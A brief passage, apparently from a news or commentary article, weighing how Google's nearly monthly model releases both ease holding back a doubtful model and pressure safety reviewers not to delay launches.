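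Frequent releases have one advantage for safety. When the next release is a month away, Google loses less by holding back a model it has doubts about, and it can fix a fault sooner. But Pichai has told investors to expect nearly monthly releases, so a reviewer who delays a launch may make the company miss a public target.
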